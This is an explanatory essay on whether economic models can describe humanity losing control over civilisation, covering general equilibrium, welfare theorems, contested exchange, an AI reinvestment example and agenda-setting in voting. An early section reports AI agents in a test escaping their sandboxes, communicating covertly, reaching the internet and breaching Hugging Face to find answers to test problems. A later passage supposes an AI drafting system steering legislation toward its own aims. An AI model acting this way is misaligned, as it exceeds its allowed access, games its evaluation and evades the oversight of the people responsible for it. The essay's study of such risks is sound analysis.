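# Economic models and loss of human control over civilisation

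## What it would mean for a civilisation to be in control

Loss of human control over civilisation is the prospect that humanity as a whole will lastingly lose the ability to decide its future. Most people who have written about it work on artificial intelligence (AI), and they have drawn more on engineering and philosophy than on economics. Economists have mathematical models of many related subjects, including how economies grow, how an employer gets good work from someone she cannot watch, how rivals divide a prize they are fighting over, and how voters restrain a government. But they have no accepted model in which humanity controls its civilisation and can lose that control. The question is whether anyone could still use an economic model, existing or repaired, to find out if humanity is losing control, and how fast.

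Writers on AI use the phrase "loss of control" for two different events, either of which can happen without the other. One is loss of control of a system, as when a company can no longer direct or stop an AI system it has built, and the other is humanity losing control over where its civilisation is going.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models were working as AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can affect outside them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, messaged one another through a channel nobody had opened to them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where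 developers share AI models and data. No person had directed them to do this. Many of the agents were stuck on test problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and went looking for the answers elsewhere. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

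Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff began stopping the test runs and, the next day, traced the connection to Hugging Face. They later locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of others.

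For those days, and arguably since late May, OpenAI had lost control of a system. An internal team had seen some of the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. By the company's account, it could have halted the tests at any time, but it did not know there was a reason to. Meanwhile, people at both companies continued to set goals (contain the incident, report it, find the culprit, shut it down) and achieve them. Nothing suggests that humanity had less say over its future at the end of July than at the beginning. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", meaning evidence that highly capable agents can already work around technical controls and take dangerous actions when proper safeguards are missing.

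The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems need not be catastrophic. Conversely, even if every AI system in the world obeyed its operator perfectly, the operators might each have sensible reasons to hand over one decision after another, until people no longer decided anything important. This is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power.

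### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to come about, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. Someone who hopes to win a lottery without cheating does not control whether they win, because luck is not reliable. Faster-than-light travel is not attainable, because physics forbids it. What is attainable also changes with circumstances. Putting a person on the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history but became one in the twentieth century.

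Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to reach them. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s has a high chance of reaching it. An entity is in control of a goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = "yes". It is in control without qualification if every pair of goal and system it chooses gives "yes". An entity can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the second is a step towards the first. For example, a delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time without controlling how its driver takes a particular bend.

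A weakness of this notation is that an entity that lowers its goals as its powers shrink gets "yes" every time. A humanity that had given up asking for anything except food and entertainment, and reliably received both, would pass the test. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss when an entity can no longer set goals in some domain, but f(g, s) does not register this loss because it takes in only the goals the entity still sets. Applying the test to a civilisation therefore requires fixing which goals matter. At this scale, Chin and colleagues refer to humanity's capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it inhabits. Their general definition also requires achieving goals, so civilisational control is humanity's collective ability to set, revise and achieve goals that determine what future it lives in. Loss of control is the lasting reduction of that ability.

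Chin and colleagues describe humanity as an entity with no seat of authority, no explicit goals and no control loop (a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting) that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions through culture, markets and the spread of ideas. Yet it sometimes behaves as if it had a steering mechanism. Their example is the ozone layer. Humanity sensed that gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning the layer, collectively decided to ban them and put the ban into effect, and the layer has gradually begun to recover.

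The example shows that control at this scale is possible, but not that it is usual. CFCs were one family of chemicals with a measurable effect, and industry could find substitutes. Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a case of humanity setting itself a goal, but humanity was much less successful in achieving it, and global emissions kept rising. They add war as a case where the loop produces decisions that make humanity worse off. Any measurement of loss of control would have to start from this mixed record.

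### Rival definitions

Most other definitions concern machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". According to the report, expert opinion on whether this will happen ranges from implausible to likely, and some experts take seriously outcomes that include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Chin and colleagues list the 2026 edition among the works that define the problem as AI systems operating outside human control.

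The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separately discusses personal autonomy, which it defines as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. This is close to Chin and colleagues' definition, applied to individuals. The evidence also concerns individuals. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with AI support. A civilisation differs from both a person whose skills can fade and a machine that someone operates, so applying findings about either to a civilisation requires further argument.

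Even for AI systems, whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI had clearly lost the ability to direct its agents reliably in July 2026, so the breach qualifies on a natural reading. It does not qualify under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, because the company had a way to regain control and did so.

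In Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noted this disagreement and proposed degrees of loss of control instead of a single dividing line. They collected concrete scenarios from the literature and placed twelve of them on two axes, severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The twelve scenarios fell into three groups.

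- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain, and whose economic cost falls below the level at which US agencies treat something as a national event.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent; the example they give is human extinction.

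The Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation, based on what the companies have disclosed. The scale helps officials decide how serious a warning to issue. But Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and they excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. That omission is hard to avoid with an economic measure, because a civilisation that grows richer every year while its people decide less and less shows no economic damage.

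### All at once, or by degrees

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring it, possibly while people go on living in material comfort. They also distinguish two routes to disaster that need different explanations. On the abrupt route, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. On the gradual route, AI takes over consequential authority, human agency erodes, and then the means of taking authority back disappear. They stress that people who delegate authority have not been disempowered if they can still replace the delegate and revise the arrangement.

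The two routes can also combine. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as models departing so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes. It borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a gradual start as more likely, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. This is an expert judgement, not a measured frequency.

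How fast, then? Sienicki and Sienicki write down the obvious candidate for a measure. Let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. They are careful about how little this delivers. Neither term has an agreed measure, so the subtraction has no units. A widening gap may still leave safeguards adequate, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula gives the question of speed a shape and no answer.

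Chin and colleagues give reasons to doubt that loss of control always involves AI pulling ahead of its overseers. Humans can lose control without AI gaining any. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If those few similar models share a blind spot, many firms could make the same mistake at the same time, and people would lose control of outcomes they cared about. An economic model that treats control as a fixed total, so that AI gains whatever humans lose, would miss such cases.

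### Whether there was anything to lose

Some critics reject the whole inquiry because, they argue, humanity never had control of its civilisation and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021). They also discuss a related, more theoretical argument by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In that view, political systems and public debate reproduce themselves by their own logic, and outsiders can disturb them but never control them. The objection has some historical support, since nobody decided that the world should industrialise and humanity as a whole has never voted on anything.

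Chin and colleagues answer that this defines control too strictly. No system has complete control, since any goal may fail and any system may meet a disturbance it cannot handle. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without steering each sheep. Control comes in degrees and depends on which entity and which level we consider. A government can gain control while its citizens lose some of theirs, and a company can lose a van and still deliver the parcels. Chin and colleagues also observe that Watson and Brezovec recommend studying how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, which is close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control, so on this point the two sides differ mainly in emphasis.

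The reply answers the claim that there is nothing to lose. If humanity could phase out CFCs, it had some control, and that control can diminish. But the question "Is humanity losing control?" is incomplete until someone specifies the goals, the level and the date for comparison. Leaving humanity's goals implicit is also risky. Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer an entity's goals from its behaviour, and concede that this may be rather subjective. If observers inferred all of humanity's goals from where civilisation actually went, any outcome would count as what humanity wanted, and loss of control would be impossible by definition. Observers therefore need some evidence of what people want other than what they ended up with.

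### What an economic model is

An economic model is a small imaginary world that economists build to work out what follows from a few explicit assumptions. It contains agents, which may be people, households, firms or governments. Each agent has preferences, which rank outcomes from worse to better. Economists usually write these as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not measure happiness. Each agent also faces constraints, such as its income, the available technology or the law, and chooses the outcome it ranks highest among those the constraints allow.

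Because one agent's choice changes what is best for another, economists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no agent would gain by changing its own choice, given what the others do. For example, suppose two villages on a lake can each fish lightly or hard, and each prefers a larger catch. If both fish lightly, each lands 30 tonnes a year. If one fishes hard and the other lightly, the first lands 40 tonnes and the second 10. If both fish hard, they deplete the stock and each lands 20. Whatever its neighbour does, a village lands more by fishing hard (40 rather than 30, or 20 rather than 10). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to fish hard, although both would prefer the larger catches they would get if both fished lightly.

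Economists most often judge outcomes by a standard named after Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The equilibrium of 20 tonnes each fails, since both villages would prefer 30 each. The outcome with 30 each passes. The lopsided outcome, with 40 for one village and 10 for the other, also passes, because any change that helps the poorer village leaves the richer one with less fish. Whether an outcome is Pareto efficient doesn't depend on whether it is fair or who chose it.

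Economists call a variable exogenous if they set its value from outside the model, and endogenous if the model determines it. In the lake example, the tonnages are exogenous and the choice to fish hard is endogenous. To work out how fast the fish are running out, an economist must make this year's stock depend on last year's catch, so that the decline results from the villagers' behaviour. Similarly, if human influence falls in a model only because its author assumed it would, the model describes a loss of control but doesn't explain its pace.

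For any model, we can ask who is in control, what they control, how they can lose that control within the model, and whether they can regain it. The last question distinguishes a temporary loss from a lasting one. In the lake example, each village controls how hard its own boats fish, but no one controls the total catch, because the model has no agent that represents the two villages acting together. Neither village can lose the control it has, because its options never change. The villages lack joint control of the lake from the start, and they can gain it only if the economist adds something to the model, such as a treaty with fines for hard fishing, and explains why they would keep to it.

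## Why the standard market model has no place for control

The lake has two villages and one kind of fish. The standard economic model of a whole market economy allows any number of households, firms and goods, but it too has no agent who acts for everyone. It began in the 1870s, when the French economist Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations in which supply equals demand in every market. Walras never showed conclusively that the equations have a solution. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) proved that they do under stated assumptions, and its version of the model became the reference case. Economists call the model general equilibrium because supply and demand in each market depend on prices in other markets. The demand for petrol, for instance, depends partly on the price of cars.

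### What the model takes as given

The model starts from a list of commodities. Each is a good or service at a particular place and date, so wheat delivered in Chicago next May is a different commodity from the same wheat delivered in June. Every household has preferences over bundles of commodities, an endowment (what it owns at the start) and shares in the profits of firms. Every firm has a set of production plans that its technology allows. All of this is exogenous, meaning it is fixed outside the model. So is the legal order, in which households own their endowments and shares, nobody steals, and everyone keeps their contracts.

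Prices and quantities are endogenous. Each firm picks the plan that earns the most profit at the going prices. Each household i picks the bundle x_i it ranks highest among those it can afford, which are the bundles that satisfy

p·x_i ≤ p·ζ_i + Σ_j α_ij (p·y_j).

Here p is the list of prices, ζ_i is the household's endowment, y_j is the plan of firm j, and α_ij is the household's share of that firm's profit. Labour counts as negative consumption, so the left-hand side is spending minus wages. In equilibrium, no commodity's demand exceeds its supply, and any commodity in excess supply has a price of zero. Arrow and Debreu did not investigate whether an economy has only one equilibrium or would ever reach one.

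The two welfare theorems connect this equilibrium to Pareto efficiency. According to the first, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that everything people care about has a market and nobody runs out of things to want. John Geanakoplos, writing for the Econometric Society, gives a short proof. Suppose some other allocation were better for everyone. At the equilibrium prices, each household's part of it must cost more than the household's income, or the household would have bought it already. Together, these parts cost more than the economy's total income, so the economy cannot supply them all.

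By the second theorem, any Pareto-efficient allocation can come about as a market equilibrium if someone first redistributes the endowments. This requires convexity, which roughly means that firms gain no advantage from sheer size and that people prefer mixtures to extremes. (An AI model that costs billions to train and very little to copy is a poor fit.)

The model comes closest to having a controller in the second welfare theorem, where someone has to choose which efficient allocation to aim for and then redistribute endowments to reach it. But no household or firm in the model does this, and no equation describes how anyone would gain or lose the power to redistribute.

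Households control their own budgets. Each chooses a bundle of goods from those it can afford and reliably gets it. The direction of the whole economy is a by-product of these choices, and no variable represents anyone's ability to set it. The model treats the same good at different dates as different commodities, so each household settles its purchases for every future date at the outset and afterwards only carries them out. Control over a civilisation includes the ability to revise its goals, and this model has no later moment at which anyone could revise them.

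### Order without a controller

Economists deliberately built the standard market model without a controller. In his Nobel lecture, *General Economic Equilibrium*, Arrow (1973) described the coherence of vast numbers of seemingly separate decisions as a recurrent theme of economics since Adam Smith. Buyers can usually buy what they planned to, and sellers are rarely left with large amounts of goods that nobody wants. Arrow thought laymen were so used to this that they never asked how it happened.

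Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could deliberately coordinate an economy, because no one could collect the necessary knowledge, which is scattered among millions of people. In his example, a tin mine closes or someone discovers a new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing which of the two happened. Hayek later called this spontaneous order, meaning order that results from people's actions although none of them designed it. If he was right, adding a variable for whoever steers the economy would assume away what economists are trying to explain, which is how people coordinate without anyone steering.

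Hayek's argument shows that a planner would struggle to do what prices do, but not that anybody would choose the outcomes prices produce. The price of tin also responds to anyone with money to spend, whatever they want the tin for. Until now the buyers have been people, or organisations that people run, so the outcomes have at least reflected human purposes.

General equilibrium theory does not even support Hayek's case against planning. To explain how prices reach equilibrium, Walras imagined an auctioneer who adjusts them until supply equals demand in every market. *Walrasian Economics in Retrospect* (Bowles and Gintis, 2000) recounts how the socialist economist Oskar Lange pointed out in the 1930s that a central planner could do the auctioneer's job just as efficiently. Bowles came to see Lange's point in 1969, when he found he could easily repackage his Harvard microeconomics course as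 "The Theory of Economic Planning" at the University of Havana. Hayek himself apparently concluded that conducting the debate in Walras's terms had been a mistake. Whoever set all the prices in a real economy would have enormous power, but the auctioneer has none, because he has no preferences and can only announce the prices that balance supply and demand.

### Solved political problems

The economist Abba Lerner wrote in 1972 that "an economic transaction is a solved political problem". Before two people can trade a field, someone must settle who owns it, what the owner may do with it and who will enforce the sale. In Lerner's view, economics gained its standing among the social sciences by choosing solved political problems as its domain. If loss of control consists of such problems becoming unsolved, a theory that assumes they are solved will not describe it.

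In *The Revenge of Homo Economicus* (1993), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis objected that many ordinary transactions are not solved. They used the term "contested exchange" for cases where something is valuable to the buyer and costly for the seller to provide, but no court or other third party will enforce its delivery. The parties then have to enforce their claims themselves, and what each gets depends on how well they can do so.

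Employment is their main example. A contract can specify a worker's hours but not how hard she tries. Her employer therefore pays her more than the least she would accept, and renews the contract only if her work is good enough. Let v be the value to her of having the job, over all the years she expects to keep it, and z the value of what she would have without it. If v is £300,000 and z is £250,000, dismissal would cost her £50,000. The threat of dismissal works because of this difference, v − z, and if it were zero, she would have no reason to obey.

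For v − z to stay positive, some people must want such jobs at the going wage and be unable to get them. Bowles and Gintis call the side of a market that can always find a partner the short side, and say it has power over the other side. Employers are on the short side of labour markets and lenders are on the short side of credit markets. The employer and the worker are both better off than if the employer could pay no premium. But the arrangement is not Pareto efficient, because both would prefer higher pay in return for more effort if they could enforce that bargain.

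Other economists replied that if these premiums were large, employers would recover them by selling jobs for an upfront fee, which employers rarely do. Bowles and Gintis answer that workers would see a fee as unfair and retaliate by working less. They cite laboratory labour markets in which the few "firms" that offered the minimum wage did worse than those that relied on workers to reciprocate fair treatment. They call such experiments only suggestive, because people may behave differently in a real workplace.

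Under contested exchange, some people have power over others in a competitive market, even without monopoly or political influence. People can gain or lose this power, for example when unemployment or the ownership of property changes. But this power is always one party's power over another, so we could not learn what humanity as a whole can decide by adding up the power of every employer over every employee.

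### Who reinvests

The same gap matters for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do. Suppose people own 99% of an economy's wealth, and AI-run entities that belong to nobody else own the remaining 1%. Both earn the same yearly return r. People spend half of this income and reinvest the other half, while the entities reinvest all of it. If total wealth starts at 100, then after t years people own 99(1 + r/2)^t and the entities own (1 + r)^t. The two amounts are equal when

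((1 + r)/(1 + r/2))^t = 99.

This takes about 99 years at a return of 10%, and about 25 years at 50%. After the same time again, the entities own 99%, the reverse of the starting position.

Every trade is voluntary, and people become much richer. At a 10% return, their wealth has grown more than 120-fold by the time the entities' wealth equals it. Every condition of the first welfare theorem also holds. Arrow and Debreu's consumers include institutions as well as families, and an institution that only wants to own as much as possible at the final date fits their assumptions about preferences. In their model, owning half the wealth means being able to buy half the goods and nothing more. The shift looks more serious under contested exchange, because wealthy parties tend to be the employers and lenders, who give orders.

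The result comes from the difference between two growth rates, r/2 and r, so anything that narrows the difference delays the crossing.

| Change to the example | Years until shares are equal, 10% return | Years until shares are equal, 50% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 25 |
| 25% tax on the entities' returns | 195 | 48 |
| People reinvest 90% of their income | 503 | 136 |
| 50% tax on the entities' returns | Never | Never |

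The tax rows assume that the government spends the revenue. If it put the money into a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on citizens' behalf, people's share would fall less. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that economists are already evaluating such funds, along with taxes on robots, computing power and tokens (the units of text that language models process).

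The example leaves out wages, which would give people more to invest and delay the crossing. It also holds the return constant, although returns usually fall as capital accumulates, which would slow the shift. But AI-run entities might invest better than people do. If they earned 15% while people earned 10%, the shares would be equal after about 50 years.

Ownership law could prevent the shift altogether. In Arrow and Debreu's model, households or other consumers hold all the shares in each firm's profit, so an AI-run company with human shareholders makes people richer however much it reinvests. If the law required every asset to ultimately belong to a human, people would always own all wealth, at least on paper. They might still be unable to direct managers who understood the business far better than they did. The model also includes no one who could pass such a law or raise the tax.

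### Assumptions that AGI could break

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in February 2026 that most economic modelling of a world with AGI is irrelevant or misleading. He attributes this to assumptions so basic that economists rarely list them. Two of these are that human preferences would stay stable around much more capable AI and that property rights can be taken as given. Kulveit observes that a property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company. Its value ultimately depends on the state's monopoly on force and on its ability and willingness to enforce the entry. Economists who assume secure property are therefore also making an assumption about who governs.

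Kulveit also questions whether the agents in such a model can be counted, since AI systems can be copied, merged or run as many instances at once. This weakens the argument from comparative advantage, a common reason for optimism about jobs. The argument is that people will still find work even if AI is better at everything, because AI that spends its time on one task gives up the chance to do a more valuable one. But if its operator can start another copy, one more task costs only what it takes to run that copy. Kulveit grants that comparative advantage would still hold as a theorem, though it would be compatible with human wages falling to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

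His complaint about the split between capital and labour applies directly to Arrow and Debreu's model. Firms produce capital, and people own it and supply labour. AGI would be both capital and labour, since firms could manufacture it and it would do the work. Arrow and Debreu assume that firms cannot run production backwards, turning outputs into the inputs that made them. Their simplest justification is that all production needs some labour and no firm can produce labour. The assumption might hold on other grounds, but AGI is a harder problem for their more realistic proof that an equilibrium exists. That proof requires every individual to be able to supply some kind of labour that is useful in making things people want. They concluded more generally that everyone must either own some asset or be able to do some work with a positive price. If AGI made a person's work worthless and they owned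 nothing, the proof would no longer cover their economy. The model also excludes any consumption too small to keep a person alive, so it cannot describe what would happen to that person.

Arrow said in 1972 that, according to theory and more than a century of history, workers made redundant by new technology find other jobs. During that period, however, no machine could also do the jobs they moved into.

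Kulveit's remaining criticism concerns consumption. Economists ultimately trace the value of output to the people who consume it. If AI systems owned capital and pursued goals of their own, their spending would arguably be consumption too. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) worked out how this would affect the first welfare theorem. He gives every AI system one of four statuses: a tool, a delegate acting for someone, an agent whose welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions, or a welfare subject that counts for moral reasons such as being conscious. Whether an outcome is efficient then depends on how these statuses are assigned.

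This determines whether the AI-run entities' growing share in the reinvestment example is efficient. It is efficient if their welfare counts. If they are only tools, it is inefficient, because giving their wealth to people could make people better off without harming anyone whose welfare counts. The standard model cannot settle whether the entities count, because economists must decide whose welfare counts before they can use it.

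Perrier's second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026) deals with the second welfare theorem. If AI systems can be copied, merged and split, the list of agents changes over time, and comparing welfare before and after requires a rule about which of them count as the same agent. Perrier also introduces non-fungible rights, for which no quantity of goods could exactly compensate the holder if they changed. If people value their say in their future this way, a government could not make up for its loss by redistributing wealth. Of the versions of the welfare theorems discussed here, this one comes closest to treating control as valuable in itself. But each right belongs to one individual, and a civilisation could lose its ability to make decisions collectively even if every individual right stayed intact.

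### Which conclusions fail?

In Kulveit's illustration of the danger of hidden assumptions, an analysis ignores ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. The analysis then holds in only 0.6% of cases. This figure assumes that the ten are independent and that any one of them is enough to overturn the result. Few published models have been shown to be that fragile.

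One sympathetic reader replied by asking which published conclusions stop following once AI systems can be consumers or can influence what people want. The reader thought that predictions of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, would survive. Kulveit named two works, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates modest productivity gains, and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and said that both rest on implicit assumptions he considers very unlikely to hold. That is a reason to doubt their forecasts, but it does not show that their conclusions fail to follow from their assumptions, and it leaves most of the reader's question unanswered.

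The reader seems to be right about growth and wages. A model of how much an economy produces does not have to specify who enjoys the output. The reassuring conclusions are most at risk of being wrong, such as the claims that people will always find decently paid work and that an efficient outcome must be good for people. Both depend on facts about the human economy that AGI could change. These are the conclusions that matter to someone worried about loss of control, but challenging them is a much narrower criticism than challenging most of the economics of AGI.

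In an August 2026 paper, Keyun Ruan proposes replacing the standard of value. She argues that with AGI, market prices, satisfied preferences and total output could all diverge from what is good for people. For example, an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants that it had helped to create. Her Flourishing Value Theory defines something's value as the difference it makes to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, within social and planetary limits. Part of that ability is agency, which includes having real options, being able to refuse and to revise one's own aims, and helping to govern the systems that shape one's choices. Under the theory, gains elsewhere cannot make up for pushing any of the essentials of flourishing below a minimum.

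Ruan's standard is much closer to control than Pareto efficiency is. Someone using it could object to the reinvestment example if people were losing their say, even while they grew richer. But Ruan leaves out equations because she thinks economists should make their value judgements openly before they formalise anything. Her theory therefore has no agents whose choices could raise or lower flourishing, and no growth rates from which to calculate whether people have 25 years or 99.

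## Whose goals count when goals conflict or can be changed

Ruan counts helping to govern as part of what lets people flourish. But people who govern together often want different things, and a civilisation can have goals of its own only if its members' goals combine into collective ones. Social choice theory is the branch of economics that studies how they might combine. Work in this field is also the closest economists have come to describing how a group can appear in every way to decide for itself while someone else gets the outcome they want.

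### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose a council of three must decide whether a park should stay a park or become housing or a market. The councillors rank these options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Market | Housing |
| Ben | Market | Housing | Park |
| Cal | Housing | Park | Market |

Suppose a council of three, Ann, Ben and Cal, must choose between a market, housing and a park. Ann and Ben prefer the market to housing, Ben and Cal prefer housing to the park, and Ann and Cal prefer the park to the market. Whatever the council chooses, two of its members would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They can occur even when each councillor's ranking is consistent, as here, so we cannot find out what the council wants by counting votes on each pair of options.

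Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions he wanted a rule to meet.

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
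- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always matches.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each person's ranking, fails the last, because a voter who already prefers one option to another can put it ahead in the total by moving the other to the bottom of her list.

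The theorem shows that no method using only people's rankings can be trusted to find a collective will in every possible case. Groups can still make decisions, and the problem does not arise when people's rankings are similar enough, as they may have been when governments agreed to ban CFCs. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

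The theorem also has less to do with control than the word "dictator" suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three he always has at least one ally, so he always wins. That makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he controls nothing.

### The power to set the agenda

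Someone can also control a vote without being a dictator in Arrow's sense, or even a voter. Suppose the council's chair has no vote but decides what the others vote on. Her first choice is to turn the field into a lorry depot, followed by the market, housing and then the park. Ann, Ben and Cal each rank the depot directly below the park, so all three would rather keep what they have.

The chair can get her depot in three votes. She first proposes housing, which beats the park with the votes of Ben and Cal. She then proposes the market, which beats housing with the votes of Ann and Ben. Finally, she proposes the depot, which beats the market with the votes of Ann and Cal. A majority approved every step, but every voter ends up worse off than at the start.

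McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that this is typical when policies vary along two or more dimensions, such as the level of tax and the level of defence spending. There is then almost never a policy that beats or ties with all others. When there is none, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to any other. His first proof assumed that voters care only about how far a policy is from their ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the chain can end at a policy everyone likes less than some alternative.

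McKelvey's voters never look ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that looking ahead does not stop the chair, though for some time theorists thought it would, at least in part. The council's preferences come from the paper's example. Suppose everyone knows there will be three votes, and the chair chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result. If the park survives the first vote, the chair can use the other two to reach the market. If housing wins the first vote, she can use them to reach the depot. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between the market and the depot. Ann and Cal prefer the depot, so they vote for housing, although Ann likes housing least of all. The three would do better if they agreed to reject every proposal, but in the model they cannot make a binding agreement.

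The outcome depends on the procedure, even though nobody's preferences change:

| Procedure | What the chair gets |
|---|---|
| The park has to be one of the options in the final vote | Housing |
| The chair announces a fixed list of votes, and the councillors look ahead | Market |
| The chair chooses each proposal as she goes, over three votes | Depot |

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the agenda-setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". This means that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both strictly prefer. The condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever she can attach payments to a proposal, and then three rounds are enough under majority rule. Other researchers have found that her power is much smaller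 when there is no deadline and voters can reopen the question for ever.

The chair controls the field under the definition used here, because she reliably gets the depot she set out to get. Yet the councillors vote freely, with equal weight and full information, and any observer who checked the procedure would find majority rule intact. Evidence that a country still holds fair votes therefore does not show whether its voters control its policy. If legislators came to rely on one AI system to draft every proposal, and that system had aims of its own, it could steer policy towards those aims while voting continued exactly as before.

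Real agenda-setters may have less power than McKelvey's result suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the result assumes the agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences and can propose as many options as she likes, however extreme. It also assumes that voters will vote for tiny improvements. The paper measures how far an electorate is from having an unbeatable central policy by the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters' ideal policies on either side. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move policy away from the centre, and the proposals may have to swing wildly back and forth, which legislators would probably notice. This is a good objection when the dispute is only about policy, but a weaker one when the agenda-setter can offer money.

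In these models, the economist assigns the chair's position at the start, and nobody can win or lose it afterwards. The models can therefore show how much control the chair has, but not how voters might lose the agenda to her or get it back. To study that, an economist would have to add a stage in which the council can replace the chair, and specify who sets the agenda for that stage.

### Escaping the cycle

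Some groups of voters never produce cycles. If the only question is how much to spend on a bridge, each voter may have a preferred sum and like other sums less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majority voting ranks the options consistently, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. There is some evidence that discussing an issue brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. But an agenda-setter can undo this consistency by bundling issues. Ali and colleagues show that she may gain from tying a simple question to others, including settled ones where she already has the policy she wants, because the extra dimensions make the whole package manipulable.

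Another way out is to collect more than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* attributes Arrow's result to the assumption, common in economics at the time, that only the order of a person's preferences matters. Voters could instead grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, with the best median grade winning. This rule meets suitably adapted versions of all five conditions, but it requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Amartya Sen similarly concluded that knowing the strength of each person's preferences does not help unless we can also compare that strength between people.

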